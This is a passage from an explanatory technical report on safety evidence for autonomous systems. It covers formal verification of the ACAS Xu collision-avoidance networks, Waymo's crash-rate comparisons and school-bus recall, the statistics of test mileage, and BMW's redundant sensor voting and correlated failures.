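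Bak and Tran did prove that the rounded version of the system always avoids a near-collision within a narrower range of drone speeds, 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. But it checks the distance only once a second, and two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second could pass through the 500-foot zone between checks. When they lowered the drone's speed to between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the proof failed, and they found the third encounter in the table.

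### The risk ratio

Regulators and developers judge collision-avoidance systems mainly by simulation. They generate a large number of encounters, fly each one with and without the system, and calculate the risk ratio:

R = P(near mid-air collision with the system) / P(near mid-air collision without it)

A ratio of 1 means no benefit, and 0 means that the system prevents every near-collision and causes none. For TCAS II version 7.1, a simulation of 500,000 encounters gave a ratio of 1.59% when both aircraft followed their advisories, compared with 1.61% for the previous version. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* compares the airliner version of ACAS X with TCAS II on simulated encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours, far more than flight tests could cover.

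The numerator combines near-collisions that the system fails to prevent with ones that it causes. Suppose 10,000 near-collisions would happen without a system. If the system fails to prevent 100 of them and causes 50 new ones, the ratio is 1.5%, an excellent result. The ratio would be the same if the system failed to prevent 150 and caused none. Bak and Tran give their second encounter as an example of what the ratio can hide.

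The compressed networks did well in this kind of test. The first network, a large one, had a near-collision probability of 1.272 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter, 18% lower than that of the table it imitated. Julian and colleagues later ran 10 million encounters to compare successive versions of the 45 small networks with an updated table.

| System | Near-collisions per million encounters |
|---|---|
| Updated table | 147.2 |
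| Small networks, first version | 184.6 |
| Small networks, second version | 156.4 |
| Small networks, final version | 145.1 |

The first version of the network was 25% worse than the table. Julian and colleagues closed the gap by removing an abrupt jump from the training scores and by training on the advisories the system would issue after its in-flight adjustments. The final version had about 21 fewer near-collisions than the table in 10 million encounters, a difference that could easily be chance.

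The networks sometimes outperform the table because their outputs vary smoothly between its grid points, whereas the table uses the value at the nearest point. In one simulated encounter, the networks issued an alert seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided a near-collision. If they had been scored only on agreement with the table, the earlier alert would have counted as an error.

All these figures depend on the encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft meet. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues weighted each simulated encounter by its relative probability. They warn that their set of encounters concentrated on near misses and that the networks' lower alert rate might not hold for a broader set.

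The mix of encounters can greatly change the overall risk ratio. Suppose a system's risk ratio is 1% in ordinary encounters but 50% when a fast aircraft overtakes a slow drone. If overtaking accounts for 0.1% of the near-collisions that would happen without the system, the overall ratio is 1.05%. If drones become common and that share rises to 5%, the ratio is 3.45%, although the system has not changed. The ratio also depends on the pilot model. In simulations of airliners, pilots' failure to respond increased risk by far more than the difference between TCAS II and ACAS Xa.

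Bak and Tran also tested how well random simulation finds the failures that their backward search had found. They drew starting positions and speeds evenly from the whole operating range and ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 near-collisions on average, or about 1 in 88,000 encounters. With a changing difference in altitude, the average was 0.07, so most batches would have contained none. The fastest drone in these changing-altitude failures flew at 343 feet per second, compared with 964 in the third encounter that the backward search found.

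*Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, describes a method that falls between random simulation and proof. It uses reinforcement learning to steer a simulator towards the most likely path to a failure. The method needs little knowledge of the system's internals, but failing to find a path does not prove that none exists.

A counterexample found by the backward search shows that a system can fail, but not how often it will. The risk ratio measures average benefit, so even a good ratio cannot rule out a rare encounter in which the system causes a collision. A regulator could reasonably approve a system with known counterexamples if they were rare enough, since TCAS II does not prevent every collision either. The regulator would still want to know about an error like the jump in bearing, which engineers can probably fix.

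### Keeping the table as a fallback

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) proposed one remedy, a hybrid that uses the network where it agrees with the table and the table's entries elsewhere. As Christensen and colleagues describe it, the researchers divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and used formal verification to check whether the network could give any advisory in a box that the table would not give there. For every box that fails the check, the system uses stored table entries instead of the network. The check covers every point in each box, but only for aircraft at the same altitude and flying at two fixed speeds.

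Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center built a version for two simplified open-source systems based on early prototypes of ACAS X. They compared the networks with the table at every grid point and stored each disagreement.

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Network agrees with table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
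| Size of stored exceptions | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

With this design, the network's accuracy no longer affects whether the advice matches the table at the grid points, and a less accurate network only makes the list of exceptions longer. Even a 2% error rate can require a lot of memory, as the last column shows, although the researchers estimate that more compact storage would reduce that system to about 20 MiB.

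The match is exact only at the grid points. Between them, the system rounds its input to the nearest point, so it loses the smoothness that had helped the earlier networks. The simplified turning system also fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states for each network, compared with 53,792 in their version.

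The fallback can also be no safer than the table, because if the table orders a turn too late, the hybrid will too. In Bak and Tran's first encounter, the networks ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, so a table with the same range would probably fail as well. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range or adding a "do not turn" advisory. Giving the network the sine and cosine of each angle is a promising fix for the jump in bearing, since both vary smoothly as an intruder passes behind. Christensen and colleagues recommend this to improve agreement with the table but have not tested it.

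Another option is to build Bak and Tran's rounding into the aircraft's software. The aircraft would then fly with the system they can analyse, though its advice would be slightly coarser.

### How far closed-loop proofs reach

The first closed-loop proofs covered a simpler system. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, point out that simulations cannot guarantee a network's behaviour because they cover only a finite number of encounters. They worked forward, calculating a region that contains every position the aircraft could reach. Their method can allow for sensor error and delayed responses, which Bak and Tran's analysis leaves out, but it took 227 hours of processor time for one fixed pair of speeds. Under their ideal assumptions, Bak and Tran proved the rounded version of the larger networks safe at the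 same two speeds in about a minute.

A forward calculation has to overestimate the reachable region to be sure of including every reachable state. If the region includes a collision, that collision may be real or an artifact of the overestimate. Bak and Tran's backward calculation is exact for the rounded system, which makes it much better at finding real failures.

In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) proposed the closed-loop problem as a benchmark for verification tools, but the main competition still uses the single-decision version. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes Katz and colleagues' ten properties as 186 checks and allows 116 seconds for each. Some of the original checks took days, so the tools have become much faster at proving statements about one decision.

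Progress on the closed loop has been slower. In their August 2026 review, Christensen and colleagues report that no tool is both complete and able to handle large problems, citing a comparison of methods for air-to-air collision avoidance. Better tools could extend the proofs to manoeuvring intruders, noisy sensors and a wider range of speeds. But no tool could prove the original 45 networks safe over their full range, because Bak and Tran found counterexamples.

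## Waymo: judging a whole system by its record on the road

A robotaxi is too complicated for the kind of calculation researchers made for TaxiNet, and nobody has produced a closed-loop proof for one. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, has a driving record instead. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and the company publishes how often they crashed. The sensors, software, maps and remote staff all contributed to that record, so an assessor does not have to work out how their errors combine. However, serious crashes are rare, so this approach requires a lot of driving.

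### How many miles a claim needs

Suppose that harmful events happen independently and at a constant rate of λ per mile. The chance of seeing none in n miles is then e^(−λn). A fleet with a clean record may be safe, or it may have a high rate and have been lucky. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that much luck would have a probability of only 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3 / n

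After a million miles without an event, for example, the upper bound is three events per million miles.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this to road deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so to show a lower rate, a fleet would have to drive 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death. That would take 100 cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Each death would raise the upper bound on the fleet's rate and so increase the mileage needed.

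| Deaths so far | 95% upper bound on the rate | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 / n | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 / n | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 / n | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 / n | 711 million |

It takes far longer to prove a small improvement. If the human rate is λ₀ and the fleet's true rate is λ₁, the mileage needed is roughly:

n = λ₁ × (z / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

For 95% confidence, z is 1.645. If the cars are 20% safer than people, λ₁ is 0.872 per 100 million miles and n is about 5 billion miles. After that many miles, the fleet still has only a 50% chance of producing a record good enough to show that the cars are safer. To raise that chance to 80%, z must be 2.487, which gives Kalra and Paddock's larger figure of 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the fleet of 100 cars.

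The argument predates self-driving cars and appeared in two 1993 papers about software for aircraft and nuclear plants. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered the failure rates that aviation demands. To support a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300 years of continuous running on 1,000 computers. They also rejected the popular solution of having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. The benefit depends on the versions failing independently, and establishing that independence experimentally at such low failure rates would take just as long.

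Littlewood and Strigini found a similar limit in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. An assessor who starts with no strong opinion and sees a system run for t hours without failure should give only about even odds that it will run for another t hours without failure. They also examined other evidence, such as the developer's methods and earlier products, and found none strong enough to make up for what testing can't show.

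Safety is easier to demonstrate from operating experience in driving than in aviation because human drivers are much less safe than airliners. At 25 mph, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, some 270 times the aviation limit. A large fleet can therefore gather enough evidence, but it has to carry the public while doing so unless the developer can reduce the miles required with a redundant design or faster simulation.

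### What 271 million miles contain

Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars have had with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences. The intervals allow only for chance variation in Waymo's own crashes.

| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
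|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

These are crashes involving Waymo's cars, whoever was at fault. The largest reduction in number of crashes is at intersections, where the cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles against an expected 404. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes against an expected 169, and these make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The published totals do not show in how many of these the Waymo car was struck from behind.

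Waymo's researchers developed the method in peer-reviewed papers. The first large comparison covered 7.1 million miles, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises its result as 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmark. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. The estimate for injury crashes has barely changed since the first comparison, although the mileage has grown almost fortyfold. Measuring the effect on serious-injury crashes required more miles, because human drivers would have been expected to have only one or two such crashes in the first 7.1 million.

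### Building a human driver to compare with

The human figures are based on police crash records and state estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where it has driven too little for a comparison. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that hits another car after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of those drivers, but that rate would look twice as bad next to the number of human crashes per mile. According to Waymo, the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

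The next adjustment is for where in the county the cars drive. If people in a county crash six times per million miles downtown and twice in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown, their average is 2.8. For robotaxis that do 70% of their driving downtown, the fair comparison would be 4.8. A robotaxi rate of 2.4 would be only 14% below the county average but half the adjusted figure. Waymo makes this correction for small areas of each city. Crash rates are also generally higher late at night, but Waymo cannot correct for time of day because the state mileage figures are annual averages.

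Many people also never report their crashes. Waymo uses a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so it divides the police figure by 0.68. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%. Waymo does not correct the figures for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those comparisons probably understate its cars' advantage slightly.

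The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Waymo's injury-crash rate there is 0.67 per million miles, not much higher than its 0.56 in Phoenix. But the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so the reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix. That gap is mostly due to differences between human drivers in the two cities, or in how the cities record crashes.

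The comparison is also with everyone on the road, including drunk drivers and people in old cars, so a buyer or regulator might reasonably ask for a stricter one. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re made one using liability insurance claims over 25 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest vehicles. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference. Waymo says it cannot yet calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

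### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how the researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not real crashes, then kept only those they judged an ordinary person would have reported to the police. This left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, a reduction of 68%. The interval around that reduction is roughly 60% to 76%, accounting only for chance.

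Those judgements could be wrong in individual cases, but the two rates would be equal only if the researchers had overlooked about 140 reportable crashes. For injury crashes alone, they found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Their results varied by city. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

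IIHS did the analysis independently but relied on data from Waymo: the crash reports that the company files with the federal government and the mileage it chooses to publish. No rule requires companies to report their miles, and other operators do not, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. IIHS's president, David Harkey, concluded that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

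*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. If Waymo's crash rate is further below the human rate for one type than it is overall, that type should make up a smaller share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The results agree with the large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes. But two fleets can have the same mix of crashes and very different numbers of them, so this method cannot confirm the overall reduction. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) also caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

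### Which severities the record can settle

The evidence is strongest for crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag. Human drivers' true injury-crash rate would have to be less than a fifth of Waymo's estimate to cancel the reduction in those crashes, and no known problem with the benchmark causes an error nearly that large. The reduction in serious injuries is also well established for the five cities together, even though it is based on three crashes, but not for every city individually.

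| City | Miles (millions) | Serious crashes expected from humans | Waymo | Upper bound on Waymo's rate, per million miles | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 32 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 4 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 2 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but its cars could have had none in 8.6 million miles there even if they were more dangerous than human drivers. Austin is a borderline case.

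More driving will not settle the comparison with human drivers for minor crashes, because the Waymo and human data define a crash differently. Waymo's sensors register contacts that a person would ignore, and in 41% of its reported crashes neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Since June 2025, federal rules have required reports of all crashes with more than $1,000 of damage, but only certain kinds of crash below that amount. Waymo (2025) explains in its release notes that it has stopped making this comparison because no human data follow the same rule.

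Deaths, by contrast, are clearly defined but too rare. At the national rate, 271.3 million miles of driving would involve about three deaths, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets, since it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo includes deaths in its figures for serious crashes but does not yet report them separately, because it considers the mileage too small.

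This could change fairly soon. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or nearly 4 million a week. If its cars are 80% less deadly than the national average, 578 million miles would give Waymo an 87% chance of showing that they are safer than people, since the test allows up to two deaths over that distance. At the present pace, Waymo would reach that distance in about a year and a half. If the cars are only 20% less deadly, showing that they are safer would take decades.

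### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around one. NHTSA opened an investigation that October and said the car had passed the bus's crossing arm near children who were getting off. Waymo's fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

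Waymo recalled its software in December 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a defect that could let a car that had stopped or was stopping for a bus move off again before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its arm. As in the Uber and Cruise crashes, detection was therefore not the main problem. Waymo said it had updated every affected car by 17 November 2025, before it filed the recall.

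The violations continued, and the NTSB is investigating incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, along with similar ones. It has not yet determined a probable cause. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a student was crossing the street, and Atlanta's schools had recorded six. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) reports that Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March.

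The later incidents show that the update did not eliminate the violations, but a recall query is not a finding that the fix failed. Most incidents could have occurred after the update even if the rate had dropped, because Waymo drove perhaps four times as many miles between the update and the end of June 2026 as it had in the three months before the update. A better measure would be violations per encounter with a stopped bus, but neither Waymo nor NHTSA has published that figure. Without it, we also cannot say whether the cars commit these violations more often than human drivers, who pass stopped buses too.

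None of this appears in the crash statistics, because a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone hasn't crashed. If one such violation in a hundred injured a child, the 25 violations the two school districts recorded would add 0.25 expected injuries to a total of 183. Waymo could have a much worse problem with school buses and still report an 82% reduction.

Human drivers make this mistake too, but they make it separately and for different reasons, whereas a software defect is in every Waymo car on the same release. The defect is worse because the whole fleet repeats it, but it is also easier to find and to correct with one update. An average over all miles does not help to find or correct it. Regulators and school districts found this problem by looking at individual incidents.

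A real injury can be almost as hard to see in the average. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA opened a separate investigation. The crash is one of 183 injury crashes in the statistics, which don't show whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly outside a school at drop-off time.

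### Old miles and new software

The recall also shows that an old record may be weak evidence about a new release. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* says the recall covers software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release. Waymo had passed 100 million miles in July. If the defect arrived with the August release, as those dates suggest, none of the earlier miles could have exposed it.

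Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because dividing them would leave too few for each. It points out that researchers often group products this way, for example when they evaluate automatic braking systems from several manufacturers together. The pooled record shows how Waymo's service has affected road safety so far, but it is weaker evidence about the software in the cars today. At the other extreme, an assessor could discard the old miles after every update. Waymo would then need to drive 14.3 million miles without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that a new release has a lower rate of serious crashes than human drivers, who have 0.21 per million miles.

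Conservative Bayesian inference is a compromise between the two. An ordinary Bayesian calculation starts from a complete distribution of beliefs about the crash rate, which nobody can really justify. Strigini, Littlewood and colleagues at City, University of London ask the assessor for only one or two statements of belief about that rate, then assume the least favourable distribution that fits them. Zhao, Strigini and colleagues applied the method to driverless cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019).

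Suppose the assessor is willing to state a confidence θ that the new release has a crash rate of no more than ε. The aim is to show that the rate is below a higher limit, p. The least favourable possibility is that the rate is exactly ε if the assessor is right and only just above p if not, because a clean record does least to separate those two cases. After n miles without a crash, the confidence that the rate is below p is at least:

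θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Here p is the human rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. The older software had three crashes in 271.3 million miles, so we can be more than 99.9% certain that its average rate was below 0.05 per million miles, and we use 0.05 as ε. If engineers are 90% confident that the new release's rate is also below 0.05, then 4.7 million miles without a serious crash raise their confidence that it is safer than human drivers to 95%.

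| Confidence that the new release is below 0.05 | Miles without a serious crash for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 18.4 million |
| 80% | 9.7 million |
| 90% | 4.7 million |
| 95% | None |

The mileage in the first row is higher than the 14.3 million miles needed with no prior opinion because the simpler calculation supports a weaker claim. It shows only that a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would rarely have such a clean record, not that the new release is probably safer.

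The number of new miles needed depends almost entirely on how confident the engineers already are. If they are 95% sure, as in the last row, they need none. That confidence has to come from evidence other than the old record, such as the size of the change, comparisons of the two versions in simulation, and how often earlier updates made things worse. Under this method, the engineers must at least state their confidence as a number that others can challenge. Waymo's fleet now covers 4.7 million miles in little more than a week, so the check is quick, but the cars would be driving those miles among the public after the release.

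Waymo's rate of injury crashes varies only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across its five cities, which is a fair reason to expect a similar rate in a sixth city that resembles them. In Atlanta, 8.6 million miles were enough to show that injury crashes were well below the human rate. But none of the five cities has much snow, so Waymo's 271 million miles are evidence about how it would handle ordinary traffic in Minneapolis in January, but almost no evidence about how it would handle ice.

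### Deciding before the miles exist

Waymo has to decide whether to release each version before that version has any public mileage. It says it makes this decision through a safety case, whose main claim is that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo breaks this claim down by type of hazard, sets acceptance criteria, and tests every candidate release against them. A separate review examines whether the process is appropriate. The crash record serves as a check on the process afterwards, and Waymo says it is not meant to show that the cars are "safe enough".

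The evidence comes from three layers, which Webb and colleagues described in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). The first is the vehicle's architecture, including its sensors, computers, steering and brakes, much of which engineers can judge by conventional component requirements and hazard analysis. The second is driving behaviour, which Waymo tests by running the complete software in simulation, on closed tracks and on roads. The third is operations, such as remote assistance and incident handling.

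To judge behaviour, Waymo compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict. This is a stricter standard than the average driver, and crash rates cannot be used to make the comparison. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The first result is limited evidence of driving skill, because any software that obeys the speed limit and is never drunk would avoid many of these crashes. Simulated crashes can be chosen for their danger, so they provide evidence about deaths that 271 million miles of driving cannot yet provide, but only as far as the simulation is accurate.

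Waymo's public summary of the process gives no numerical limits, so outsiders can check the crash record much more thoroughly than the decision to release. Both the software with the school-bus defect and the update meant to correct it went through this process. Evidently, either Waymo's criteria did not include a test that reproduced what the cars did beside a stopped bus, or the cars passed the test and behaved differently on the road.

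## Two ways to need fewer test miles: BMW's redundant design and Michigan's accelerated simulation

Waymo's crash record became persuasive only after its cars had driven many millions of miles on public roads. A developer that wants good evidence before release has to learn more from each test. BMW's engineers give the car three separate ways to detect an obstacle, measure how often each one fails, and calculate how often two fail together. Researchers at the University of Michigan make dangerous traffic far more common in their tests, then adjust the crash rate to account for the added danger. The BMW calculation depends on knowing how correlated the sensors' failures are, and the Michigan estimate depends on how closely the traffic model matches real drivers.

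### A risk budget for each situation

The BMW Personal Pilot L3 drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. It is a Level 3 system, so the driver may look away but must take over when asked. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the method BMW used to develop the system and get it approved. They chose the numbers in their examples for clarity, which made them somewhat less realistic, so the figures below illustrate the method and are not BMW's results.

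The engineers start from the rate at which human drivers cause injuries. In the example, accident statistics show 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours of comparable driving, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The car's total rate must be lower than this by a chosen safety factor. The engineers then divide the permitted risk among hazardous situations. For each situation, the injury rate is:

λ(injury) = λₛ × p_b × p_c × p_i

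Here λₛ is how often the situation arises, p_b is the chance that the car responds wrongly, p_c is the chance that a wrong response leads to a collision, and p_i is the chance that the collision causes an injury of a given severity.

Suppose the car meets a stopped vehicle sticking out into its lane once every 50 hours. If the car does not respond, it always hits the vehicle, and one such collision in ten is fatal. If the engineers allow this situation to cause 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, the car's probability of failing to respond can be at most 10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷, or once in two million encounters.

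The engineers can use the same formula to identify hazards that need no safeguard. A tree falling into the gap between the car and the vehicle ahead would cause severe injuries only about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour even if the car never reacted, so they accept that risk. They would drop automatic lane changes if the sensors could not meet the budget for them. Werling and colleagues say that ISO 21448 calls for dividing a limit on the vehicle into requirements on each component, but is vague about how to do it.

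### Two votes out of three

To test the complete car against a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the engineers would need about two million successful encounters with a half-blocked lane, far too many for a test track. They therefore split the detection task among three channels that use camera, radar and lidar. Each channel tracks objects with its own software and checks whether the car is keeping a safe distance. The car makes an emergency stop if at least two of the three send a stop signal, so an error in one channel alone can't make the car miss an obstacle or stop needlessly.

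In the example, the engineers record 1,000 encounters, in which the three channels miss the obstacle 0, 1 and 2 times. They estimate each channel's failure probability as (failures + 1) / (trials + 2). This formula comes from treating every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the test, so even a channel with no failures gets an estimate above zero. The three estimates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The vote fails if two or more channels miss, which for independent channels has the probability:

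p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Testing the car as a whole would take roughly 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate, so the calculation reduces the testing by a factor of about 100. The reduction is larger for stricter limits. To meet the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷, three independent channels that never missed would need about 2,450 encounters instead of two million.

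Component thresholds are much easier to justify for BMW's redundant design than for the Uber or Cruise software. The voting rule is simple enough that engineers know exactly how one channel's miss affects the car, so they can work backward from an acceptable injury rate to an acceptable miss rate for each channel. The design also suits machine learning because no channel has to be nearly perfect.

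### What a small overlap costs

Like aircraft designers' calculations, this one multiplies probabilities and is vulnerable to common-cause failures. Suppose each channel misses one obstacle in 10,000. If the misses are independent, the vote fails with a probability of about 3 × (10⁻⁴)², or 3 × 10⁻⁸. The table shows what happens if some misses have a cause that affects all three channels.

| Share of each channel's misses that all three have in common | Chance that the vote fails |
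|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.1% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

With a 1% overlap, the system fails more than 30 times as often as a calculation assuming independence predicts, and the shared misses account for nearly all of the risk. Improving one channel would therefore help little unless it also reduced the overlap.

A modest test cannot rule out an overlap of this size. Even if no two channels missed the same obstacle in BMW's 1,000 example encounters, the true rate of joint misses could be as high as 0.3%, about 270 times the calculated figure. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help …*, show that this is a general problem. If two networks each fail with a small probability p and their failures have a correlation of ρ, both fail together with a probability of about:

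ρp + p²

The first term dominates unless ρ is about as small as p. By their most favourable estimate, directly testing whether perception is much safer than a human driver would take 1.5 trillion labelled images and cost €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Two independent networks would reduce this to 52 million images, but with a correlation of 0.01 the number rises to 37 billion. Showing that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Engineers who want the full saving therefore need to justify independence with something other than counts of joint failures.

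### Separate programs that failed on the same inputs

The best-known test of independence used ordinary software. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), had 27 students at two American universities write the same program without discussing it with one another. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests and then ran on one million further inputs.

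Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 tests, when about 126 such tests would be expected if the failures had been independent. In two of those tests, eight programs failed together.

Some combinations were much worse than the average. Version 25, from the University of California at Irvine, failed 97 tests. Versions 3 and 8, both from the University of Virginia, each failed on 94 of those same inputs. A system that took a majority vote of these three programs would have lacked a correct majority at least 94 times in a million. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened about once. Many other combinations would have done better, but nobody could have known which to avoid before running the tests.

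The students made some of the same mistakes because parts of the problem were hard. Several tested whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring an angle, and more than one checked for zero but forgot 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson caution that their result covers one small program, and that voting may still improve reliability, though by less than the theory predicts. The cost of writing several versions used to discourage the approach. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions cheap and that people are experimenting with them again, but lower cost does not make the versions independent.

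The errors of neural networks can overlap even more. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters. When both networks had the same training data, their errors had a correlation of 0.71. With different data, designs and starting values, the correlation was still 0.58. Each network in the second group was wrong about 10% of the time, so at that correlation both would be wrong on about 6.5% of images, compared with 1.1% if their errors were independent. The researchers also trained networks to make different errors, but this made the individual networks less accurate.

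The correlation fell further when the networks were given different views of a three-dimensional digit, a crude substitute for using different sensors. They still failed together too often to allow the large savings in test data. Camera, radar and lidar differ far more than two views of a digit, so BMW's channels probably share fewer failures than these networks did, but the experiment cannot show how many fewer.

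### How BMW's engineers model shared causes

Werling and colleagues use independence only as a starting point, because failures can share a cause. For example, both radar and lidar can have trouble separating a stationary object from the background. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and also lengthens the distance the car needs to stop. To reduce shared causes, the engineers train each channel on separate data and check that their common software tools cannot introduce the same error into all three. They then model the remaining shared causes with a Bayesian network.

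A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each quantity depends only on the quantities with arrows leading into it, its "parents". The probability of a complete outcome is the product of one term for each quantity:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = f(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × f(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

The engineers can estimate each term from a different source, such as customers' cars for speeds, track tests for detection distances and accident records for injuries, so they do not need a single data set that covers every term.

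For the half-blocked lane, the distance at which each channel detects the obstacle depends on the car's speed and the obstacle's position and angle. The car starts braking at the middle of the three distances, when the second channel signals a stop. If the channels detect the obstacle at 30, 15 and 5 metres, a car travelling at 60 km/h starts braking at 15 metres. Ignoring delays and braking at 7 m/s², it hits the obstacle at about 30 km/h. Another part of the network converts the impact speed into a chance of injury.

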